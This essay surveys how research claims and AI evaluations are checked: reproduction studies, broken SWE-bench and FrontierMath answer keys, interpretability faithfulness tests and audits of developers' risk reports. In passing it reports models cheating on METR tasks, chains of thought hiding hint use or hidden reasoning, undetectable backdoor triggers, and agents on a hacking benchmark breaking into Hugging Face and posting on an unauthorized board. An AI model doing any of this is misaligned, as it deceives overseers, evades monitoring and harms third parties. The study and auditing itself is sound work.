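A successful replication does not prove the original finding. If both studies use a questionnaire that doesn't measure what it is meant to, their results can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

### Rerunning the original analysis

Reproduction, which uses the original data, ought to be easier. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports the results of 67 teams' attempts to reproduce 64 articles published in a leading psychology journal in 2024 or 2025.

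| Where the team started | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| The raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

The rows differ because of the work done before the final analysis. Researchers remove faulty records, exclude some participants and calculate new variables from the old ones. A checker who starts with the final dataset has to trust all those decisions. Starting from the raw data tests them, but only if the authors recorded them well enough for someone else to repeat.

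A partial failure at this stage may mean only that a file is missing, but the reader still cannot trace the number in the article back to what the researchers observed. Ma cites tests of research papers in which running the work exposed failures that reviewing the text alone had missed.

### Rebuilding machine-learning papers

A machine learning paper usually describes a program, so one way to check the paper is to write the program again from the description. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, analysed his attempts to do this for 255 papers published from 1984 to 2017. He did not look at any released code, because code and paper often disagree and he wanted to test the paper. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

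Earlier studies had scored papers on features that their authors assumed would help, such as whether the data were available. Raff could compare the features with what happened when someone tried to rebuild the work. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarizes his findings:

- Clear writing helped, as did short pieces of code or pseudocode (an outline of a program in semi-ordinary language). Outlines that kept sending the reader to other sections made things harder.
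- Empirical papers tended to be easier to rebuild than theoretical ones.
- It helped if the authors posted revised versions and answered questions by email.
- Releasing code was not enough by itself.

These are correlations from one person's experience with papers he had chosen to implement. Readability is also a matter of judgement, and a paper may seem clearer to someone who has got its method to work. But the value of answering email suggests that some papers leave out details readers need, often ones they notice only when they try to write the code.

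In the same year, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a policy on submitting code, a checklist for authors and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the report on this programme, notes that several teams may have to show that a result published by a single team is false before researchers in the field change their minds.

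### AI agents that rebuild papers

AI agents can now attempt replications like Raff's. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace and colleagues gave agents 20 recent machine-learning papers and asked them to write their own code and repeat the experiments, without using the original code. The graders then ran each agent's program on a clean machine.

An attempt to replicate a whole paper rarely succeeds or fails completely, so Starace and colleagues divided each paper into a tree of smaller requirements. The smallest requirements are criteria that the attempt either meets or fails. Each larger requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the result for the whole attempt. The 20 trees contain 8,316 criteria in total. The papers' authors helped validate the trees, and while doing so they clarified their methods and shared additional material,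 much as Raff's correspondents did.

A made-up example with a very small tree shows how the scoring works:

| Part of the tree | Weight | Criteria met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code implements the method | 2 | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| The experiments run | 1 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| The results match the paper | 1 | 0 of 4 | 0% |

The total is (2 × 75% + 50% + 0%) ÷ 4 = 50%, even though the agent had confirmed none of the paper's results. Someone who saw only the total might think the agent had confirmed half of them.

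The best agent in the original tests scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral-level training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting only the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 reached 26.6%. These models date from early 2025 and later ones are far stronger, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

An expert can take tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, at about $66 per paper. The model agreed with human graders fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also made a cheaper version of the evaluation that grades only the code, without running it. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a small subset of that version, with a language model as the grader, because the full evaluation takes so much time and computing. It also stopped its agents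 after an hour, because agents in the original tests improved little after that.

In the made-up example, the cheaper version would give the agent a score of 75%. That version is useful for measuring whether agents can turn a description into a program, but it leaves out the comparison with the published results, which is the reason for replicating a paper.

Meeting the criteria for a known paper is also easier than judging a new result. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering but reached conclusions the original authors rejected. In PaperBench, people who knew the right answer had already decided which steps mattered, so its rubric trees contain much of the judgement those agents lacked.

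### Coding tests that rejected correct answers

A benchmark score is an experimental result too, and people can check it by examining the test as well as by rerunning it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix that passes hidden tests.

In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI checked the problems themselves, picking 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Someone who followed only the headline scores would have concluded that progress was slowing and that nearly a fifth of the problems were still too hard for AI.

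The most common flaw was a test that required a specific detail of the original fix. In one case, the tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. A correct fix that used any other name would fail before the tests started. Other tests checked work the model had not been asked to do. One original fix dealt with three bugs and its tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.

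The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, so the apparent plateau at 80.9% would be close to the maximum.

But the scores were also too high in some respects. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, or 6.2% of the benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had another model prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three reproduced fixes or descriptions for some of them nearly word for word.

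Reading the test files showed why correct answers failed, and reading the models' outputs showed why some answers passed when they shouldn't have. The final score didn't include either explanation.

Experts had already read these problems carefully when OpenAI made the benchmark in 2024, with three of them reviewing each of 1,699 candidates. The engineers in 2026 knew better where to look, because they knew which problems a strong model kept failing. The same method would be poor at finding tests that are too easy, since the audit left out the problems that o3 solved every time.

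### A test that required the wrong answer

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported its author's audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help.

The most common problem was that the tests barely checked the required feature. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address, so a program that still required one could pass. Another task needed a function that reports whether a value is missing from a list. The test gave it the value 3 and a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expected "false", so a model that did what the task asked would fail. The benchmark had copied a version of the test from before the original programmers corrected this mistake.

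OpenAI's own audit came later and was much larger. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers found that the tests checked too little in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken, which is between the agents' total (27%) and the engineers' (34%).

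The true share could be higher, because neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter passed. Checking a small random sample of them would have shown how much the filter missed. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set up its own system for running the benchmark's tasks and validated it by reproducing the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This was a useful check of OpenAI's arithmetic and of CAIS's system, which had needed several repairs, but it did not check the tests themselves.

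### Wrong answers in the answer key

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model submits a short program that produces its answer, and the grader compares that answer with the stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit.

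Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced on 11 May 2026 that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would now examine them. The corrected version appeared on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems:

| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
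| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

If a third of the stored answers in the old version of the benchmark were wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored only about 67%. Someone who saw a model score 60% would have assumed that it couldn't solve the other 40% of the problems, when it may have solved many of them. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the new version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. But where a model's score rose because Epoch corrected the answers, the model could already do the mathematics.

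An outsider could hardly have found the errors, because Epoch has published only 12 of the problems and keeps the rest secret so that they don't end up in training data. The secrecy protects the benchmark from the contamination that affected SWE-bench Verified, but it also prevents the public from checking the answer key. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it.

Checking took a lot of work even for people with access. At only four hours per problem, specialists would need 1,400 hours to solve all 350 again. The AI-assisted review reduced the work by identifying which problems to examine first, much as o3's failures did for the coding tasks.

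Some corrections take much less work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch found a fault in the grader for one of the hardest problems. It had kept the solutions that models submitted in earlier runs, so it could grade them again. If it had kept only the scores, it would have had to repeat the runs.

The same page lists reasons why OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath might differ from Epoch's. OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing time, or a different set of problems (one set contained 180 problems and the other 290). Two scores on the same benchmark can therefore measure different things, even if both are correct.

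### One model, several scores

The clearest example of this is GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out how to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the day of its release in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differed because ARC Prize used two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness controls what the model sees and how much of its earlier work stays available during a long task. ARC Prize got the lower score with its standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and the higher score with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage this information.

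A reader who saw only the 99.9% score would have believed that Astra had nearly completed the test, and might have compared that figure with another model's score on the standard harness. Seeing only 62.7% would have led the reader to believe that more than a third of the test was beyond Astra. Both figures are correct for the settings used. The 62.7% is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize treats it that way. The 99.9% is more relevant to someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's own tools, but it doesn't show how much another company's model would gain from a harness built for that model.

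METR, an organization that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol that are even further apart. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its three estimates for this model were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

The readings depend heavily on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the longest tasks, completing four honestly, cheating on three and failing three.

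- If cheating counts as failure, it succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, or 40%. Its time horizon is shorter than these tasks.
- If the three attempts drop out, it succeeded in 4 of 7, or 57%. Its horizon is longer than these tasks.
- If cheating counts as success, it succeeded in 7 of 10, or 70%, and its horizon is longer still.

In the last two cases, the test has no tasks long enough for the model's success rate to fall to half, so the estimate has to come from extending a curve beyond the data. The outcomes of a few attempts can then change the estimate by days or weeks.

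Someone who read that the horizon was over 270 hours would have believed the model could be trusted with projects lasting more than a month. Only the transcripts, which record what the model did in each attempt, can show that some of its apparent successes did not solve the task. Deciding how to score those attempts also takes judgement. Cheating is a failure if the question is whether the model will do the work it was given, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate its ability.

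METR had already warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only one of the three readings, 11.3 hours, is below that limit, and it must come from the strictest treatment of cheating.

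## Tests of whether an explanation of a model matches the model

METR's transcripts record what a model did, but they don't establish why. Someone can ask the model, or a researcher who has studied its internal workings, but either answer may be clear and sensible and still be wrong. Unlike a written proof, neither answer contains its own evidence, so checking it requires tests on the model.

### Convincing people and matching the model

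An explanation can be plausible, in that it convinces people, without being faithful to how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation cites the defendant's criminal record but the program relied on their postcode, the explanation does more harm the more convincing it is.

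Asking people to rate an explanation can't establish whether it matches the model. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, someone who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that an explanation helps people make better decisions, as in the experiments on readers' reliance on AI, isn't enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the wrong answers would look odd, but they would learn nothing true from the highlighting about what the model had used.

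A test of faithfulness needs a prediction that could fail:

1. Work out from the explanation what should happen if someone changes a particular part of the input or of the model.
2. Make the change and run the model again.
3. Compare the result with the prediction.

Suppose a model classifies "The film was dreadful and dull" as a negative review, and a heat map marks "dreadful" as the most important word. A tester can delete "dreadful" and see whether the classification changes, or delete everything else and see whether it stays the same. If the first deletion doesn't change the classification, the heat map may still be right, because "dull" may be enough by itself. The test assumes that each word contributes independently.

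Some other tests assume that two models which always give the same answers must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. That assumption is doubtful, because one program can find the largest of four numbers by sorting them and another can get the same answer by comparing them in pairs. The tests also capture different things, so their results can vary between tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a further criticism that many tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside.

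An explanation also simplifies the model, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs. Because a search for counterexamples will nearly always succeed, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs.

### Heat maps that ignored the network

A saliency map is a heat map that is supposed to show which parts of a picture determined how a network classified it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several ways of drawing these maps by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrawing the map each time. By the end the network couldn't recognize anything, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely.

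Maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM didn't change, no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. GradCAM and plain gradients passed the test.

A third group gave a mixed result. After many layers of randomization, viewers could still make out the bird in the photograph, although the pattern of pixels counting for and against the classification was no longer related to the pattern before randomization. To see how this can happen, consider a network that takes two pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂ and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights. A gradient map shows how much the output changes with each pixel, which is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. Some methods multiply the gradient by the picture, giving (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If the second pixel is black, x₂ is zero, so its entry in the map is zero whatever the weights are. A map made this way from a white digit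 on a black background will therefore trace the digit even if the network is random.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized over 95% of their training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backprop's maps still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any network, produced pictures much like some of the maps. People probably found the maps convincing because they highlighted the object a person would look at.

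Passing this test doesn't show that a method is faithful, since a program that used the network's weights to scatter dots at random would also pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that a failure can also depend on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, even a good map may look like an outline of it. On pictures made with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those of a random network. The test then gave no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backprop. Researchers still use the original test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

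### One neuron, three meanings

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron in a language model does by collecting the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for an early language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, and the top sentences for neuron 221 differed by source. Those from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described people taking something out of a coat or a briefcase.

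Anyone who looked at only one dataset would have formed a clear and well-supported but wrong idea of the neuron. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences, so the patterns were real. But the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets. Random mixtures of neurons also produced patterns in 27 of 33 cases, so finding a pattern did not show that a neuron had a special role.

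Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the data. Each dataset covers a narrow range of sentences, and BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the top-ranked sentences tend to resemble each other. Ten sentences are also only 0.006% of the Quora set. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did something similar by using a varied collection of texts and neurons with a narrower role, which was to predict one particular next word, but it accepts that the illusion could still occur.

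### Scoring written explanations twice

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write and score explanations for about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited a random sample of 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

The first test used each explanation to predict when its neuron would be active. It used generated sentences that fitted the explanation, and others from a large collection of text that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active for 64% of the examples that fitted the explanation, and the explanation covered 50% of the examples that activated the neuron. One neuron that was supposed to respond to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

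The original scores were high because Bills and colleagues calculated them from only ten texts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts contains it, so the score would almost never show that half the explanation is false. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by making test sentences from the explanation itself.

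Even a perfect prediction wouldn't show that the model uses the neuron for anything, so their second test intervened inside the model:

1. Give the model "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activity.
2. Give it "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activity with the recorded value.
3. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in this task.

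Huang and colleagues ran such tests on groups of neurons with explanations about numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, with the exception of numbers, the neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out had no more effect than neurons picked at random. Neurons chosen by measuring how well their activity tracked the concept had much larger effects, so the test could detect neurons that affected the model's answers. But they never found a task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. Models may spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, in which case an explanation of one neuron can be partly right and still fail this test.

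Some explanations were too vague to test. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron.

### Labels that change when the words do

In more recent work, researchers usually label the features of a second network instead of the model's single neurons. They train this network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to copy part of the model's internal activity using a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. They label each feature based on the texts that activate it. Because the labels describe the copy, an auditor can learn about the model from them only if the copy is good.

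Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether explanations match the model by paraphrasing the input to five families of models. In their leading example, the strongest features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen concerned pathogens. After a synonym replacement, the strongest features concerned workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on the feature labels would have let the request through.

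The change was measured by the overlap between the two top-20 lists, which is the number of features in both divided by the number in either. Two lists with 11 features in common contain 29 different features, so their overlap is 11/29, or 0.38. GPT-2's autoencoder had the lowest overlaps. In its worst layer, replacing one word lowered the overlap from 1 to 0.27, and having a model rephrase the sentence lowered it to 0.05, or about two features in common out of 20. Other copies had higher overlaps, up to 0.70 in the worst layer after a one-word change.

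Part of the change may come from the model rather than the copy. A synonym from a database can alter a sentence's meaning, and GPT-2's own prediction of the next word changed in 21% of the one-word paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the copy against the model directly. They adapted programs that can prove a limit on how far two networks differ across a whole region of possible inputs around a sentence, rather than only on the sentences someone tried. On GPT-2 the gap grew in later layers, and they think it became too large for meaningful interpretation. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer with this check in mind cut the provable limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to survive rewording. The programs can't yet handle a whole language model, so they had to check each layer separately.

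*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to extend findings from one input to a region around it, for example to prove that a model attends to the same words throughout that region.

### What models write about their own reasoning

Many current models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text mentions what influenced the answer, by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using the same six kinds of hint in different words. His version works like this:

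1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Choose one of the wrong options at random and ask again with a hint that points to it. The hint may say that a Stanford professor favours this option, or that it comes from stolen answers.
3. If the model switches from another option to the hinted one, infer that the hint influenced it.
4. Among these cases, count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

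In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used the hint, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. A reader of Claude's reasoning would usually have found an argument for the answer and no mention of the hint. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young's figures are higher, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his standard for an acknowledgement was broader.

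That last choice can greatly change the results. Young used two automatic judges, and for the professor hint one found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases and the other in 53.9%. The first accepted any text that matched a phrase such as "professor said". The second checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A response that mentions the professor, includes a plan to work out the answer independently and then gives the professor's option could pass the first judge but not the second.

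Step 3 is also less certain than it looks, because a model may switch to the hinted option by chance. Young made 5,976 runs with each kind of hint, so if this happened in 2% of runs, there would be about 120 switches that the hint didn't cause and the model had no reason to acknowledge. They would hardly affect the result for the stolen answers hint, where 3,232 answers changed. But only 650 changed when the hint was that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. Leaving out 120 of those would raise that hint's acknowledgement rate, the lowest of all, from 35.5% to about 44%.

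People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they know. A simpler explanation for some of it is that he asked the models to select one answer, and a reply that does only that gives no reasons.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for signs such as a model giving the same answer to contradictory questions. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, at least one of its two arguments is probably a rationalization. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

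A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. But if it can't complete a long calculation without intermediate results, those results have to appear in the text in some form, and a person or program monitoring the text has a chance to see them. One can test whether a model needs its written reasoning by cutting the text short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. Young describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which the effect varied substantially by task. He also cites an argument that chains of thought may remain highly informative for monitoring even when they aren't strictly faithful.

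The hint experiments therefore probably exaggerate how often a monitor would miss a plan that takes many written steps. The qualification "in some form" matters, though, because researchers have shown that models can hide reasoning steps in innocent-looking text. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, so auditors shouldn't assume results from earlier models still hold.

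### Turning an explanation into a proof

Most of these tests use only a sample of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses explanations to prove that a model is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, but someone who understands how the model works should be able to prove this without trying most of them.

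Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, few enough to test them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the lists.

The researchers examined the weights and found that the models work in two steps. A model first gives each number in the list a share of its attention, which grows by a factor of about 3.44 for every increase of 1 in the number. It then copies the numbers in proportion to their shares and outputs the one with the strongest signal. In the list 5, 20, 9, 18, the 20 gets about 92% of the attention and the 18 gets nearly all the rest. A list such as 19, 20, 19, 19 is harder, because the 20 gets only 53%. Under this explanation, the order of the numbers should not matter. When the researchers removed the part of the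 attention that depends on position, average accuracy was 99.93%.

This structure makes a shorter proof possible. Suppose the list is again 5, 20, 9, 18, and we want to know whether the model prefers 20 to some wrong answer. Ignoring position, each number adds a certain amount for or against 20, given that the last number is 18. Let s be the total from the 20 and the 18, a the amount from the 5, and b the amount from the 9. The model prefers 20 if s + a + b is positive. This sum is the average of s + 2a and s + 2b, the totals for the lists 5, 20, 5, 18 and 9, 20, 9, 18. If the model gets both of those lists right, it must get the original right too.

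So the proof only has to cover lists with at most three different numbers, and it accounts for position by assuming the worst order. Gross and colleagues also tried 100 even shorter proofs, which rely on more of the explanation. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
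| Examine lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Find the worst case for different parts of the model separately, with a correction | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| A cruder approximation of one part | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The first proof takes about four million times as much computation as the second. The second fails to prove the model's answer correct for about 787,000 lists, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong.

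The shorter proofs lose more because they combine worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of the model contributes 0 when the last number is small and 10 when it is large, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but a proof that handles the parts separately has to allow for 0 from each, so it can only guarantee a total of at least 0. The correction in the table recovers some of this loss by moving the second part's average contribution for each last number into the first part before handling them separately.

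A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee here but can't make it false, because the proof calculates its bound from the model's actual weights and assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how close the bound comes to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for explanations of a model's mechanism, whatever technique produced them. In the small transformers, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models whose attention followed the simple rule more closely.

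The reduction in computation grows with the size of the problem. For lists of 20 numbers, running the model on every list would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than anyone could carry out. The proof based on three different numbers ran in under two minutes and still guaranteed 88.4%.

These guarantees concern accuracy on random lists, where the right answer is clear. To prove in this way that a model is safe, someone would first have to write a formula for safety, which raises the problem of statement fidelity again.

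The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is the accumulation of small errors. An explanation of a layer is never exact, and if nobody understands how the leftover errors combine, the proof must cover the worst case. Suppose each layer adds an error of 0.01 and can at most double the error it receives. After 20 layers, the proof has to allow for an error of more than 10,000, even if the actual error stays near 0.01. This happened in the small transformers too. When Gross and colleagues simplified four matrices separately before multiplying them, the bound became useless, although simplifying their product weakened it only a little.

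The other obstacle is that people had to write each proof by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe for turning a crosscoder trained on a model into a proof. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features for many layers.

Much of the error in such a proof comes from features that affect the same neuron at once. To discourage this, the researchers changed how they trained a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer then preserved 63% of the full set's performance, compared with 10% after ordinary training. The resulting bounds are useful for single layers but still too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model.

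## Audits of developers' claims about their AI systems

Researchers can't test an explanation against a model's weights without access to them, and the companies with the most capable models keep their weights secret. The access a company grants outside auditors therefore determines which claims they can settle.

| What the auditor can do | What this can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
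| Read the report | Whether the evidence, if true, supports the conclusion | Whether the evidence is true and complete |
| Question the authors | What they meant, and what they knowingly left out | Mistakes they don't know about, or choose to hide |
| Query the model | That it can give a certain harmful answer; roughly how often it fails on inputs like those tried | That it never fails; what it could do without its safeguards |
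| Inspect the logs | What happened in the recorded runs | What nobody recorded, and why the model did it |
| Inspect and alter the weights | Whether further training brings out abilities that the model didn't show | Whether users get the same model |
| Rerun the developer's tests | Whether the score comes back | Whether the test measures what the claim is about |
| Design new tests | Whether the conclusion holds in conditions the developer didn't choose | Conditions that nobody thought of |

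*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, the ability to query the model and see its outputs, as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries give concrete evidence about the particular system, and auditors can easily repeat them without knowing how the system works. The paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. This is too strong, because the company may later change the model, users will send inputs the auditor didn't try, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test.

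Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that besides black-box access, auditors need white-box access, which lets them examine and alter the model's internal workings. They add a third kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as the training data, the code and the company's own test results.

Queries may not be enough to find hidden behavior. Suppose a model behaves well unless the request contains a secret phrase of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion such phrases, so an auditor who tries a million a day would need over 2,700 years to try them all. An auditor with the weights can calculate how changing each word would affect the output and search in the most promising direction, but even this may fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed that,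 for some simple kinds of model, someone can hide a trigger that nobody can feasibly detect, even with the weights.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, based largely on how much an auditor has to take on the company's word. They describe the first as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI. The second requires more non-public information and covers the whole company, and they want the leading companies to reach it soon. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues accept that the third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. Some of them work for organizations that do such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as experience of the problem.

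### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assesses the risk from its own models. In the first, part of a 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR received drafts with and without redactions, and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. These exchanges led to several revisions of both the report and the review. The revisions probably improved the report, but someone who reads only the final version can't see which weaknesses the review exposed.

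For a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also assessed the redactions. It looked at their general scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden material was important. Outsiders can't judge the material's importance because they can't read it.

In its most critical finding, METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk. As with The Gap, the conclusion may be true, but the argument doesn't establish it. Someone with only the published text can sometimes reach this kind of verdict, but they can't know whether the company left out better evidence.

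METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the materials Anthropic gave METR beyond the published text: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, the draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could compare these materials with one another and with its own measurements, but it had to take many of the underlying facts on trust.

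The updated review also covers changes that Anthropic was expected to make but hadn't yet published. Until Anthropic published them, readers couldn't compare METR's opinion with the text it was about. METR promised to update the review again if the published changes affected its opinion.

METR also tests models directly. On 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation. An auditor who tests a model can choose the questions, unlike a reviewer of a finished report, but the results apply only to the version the company supplied.

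### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outsiders investigated. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They had over 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorized message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

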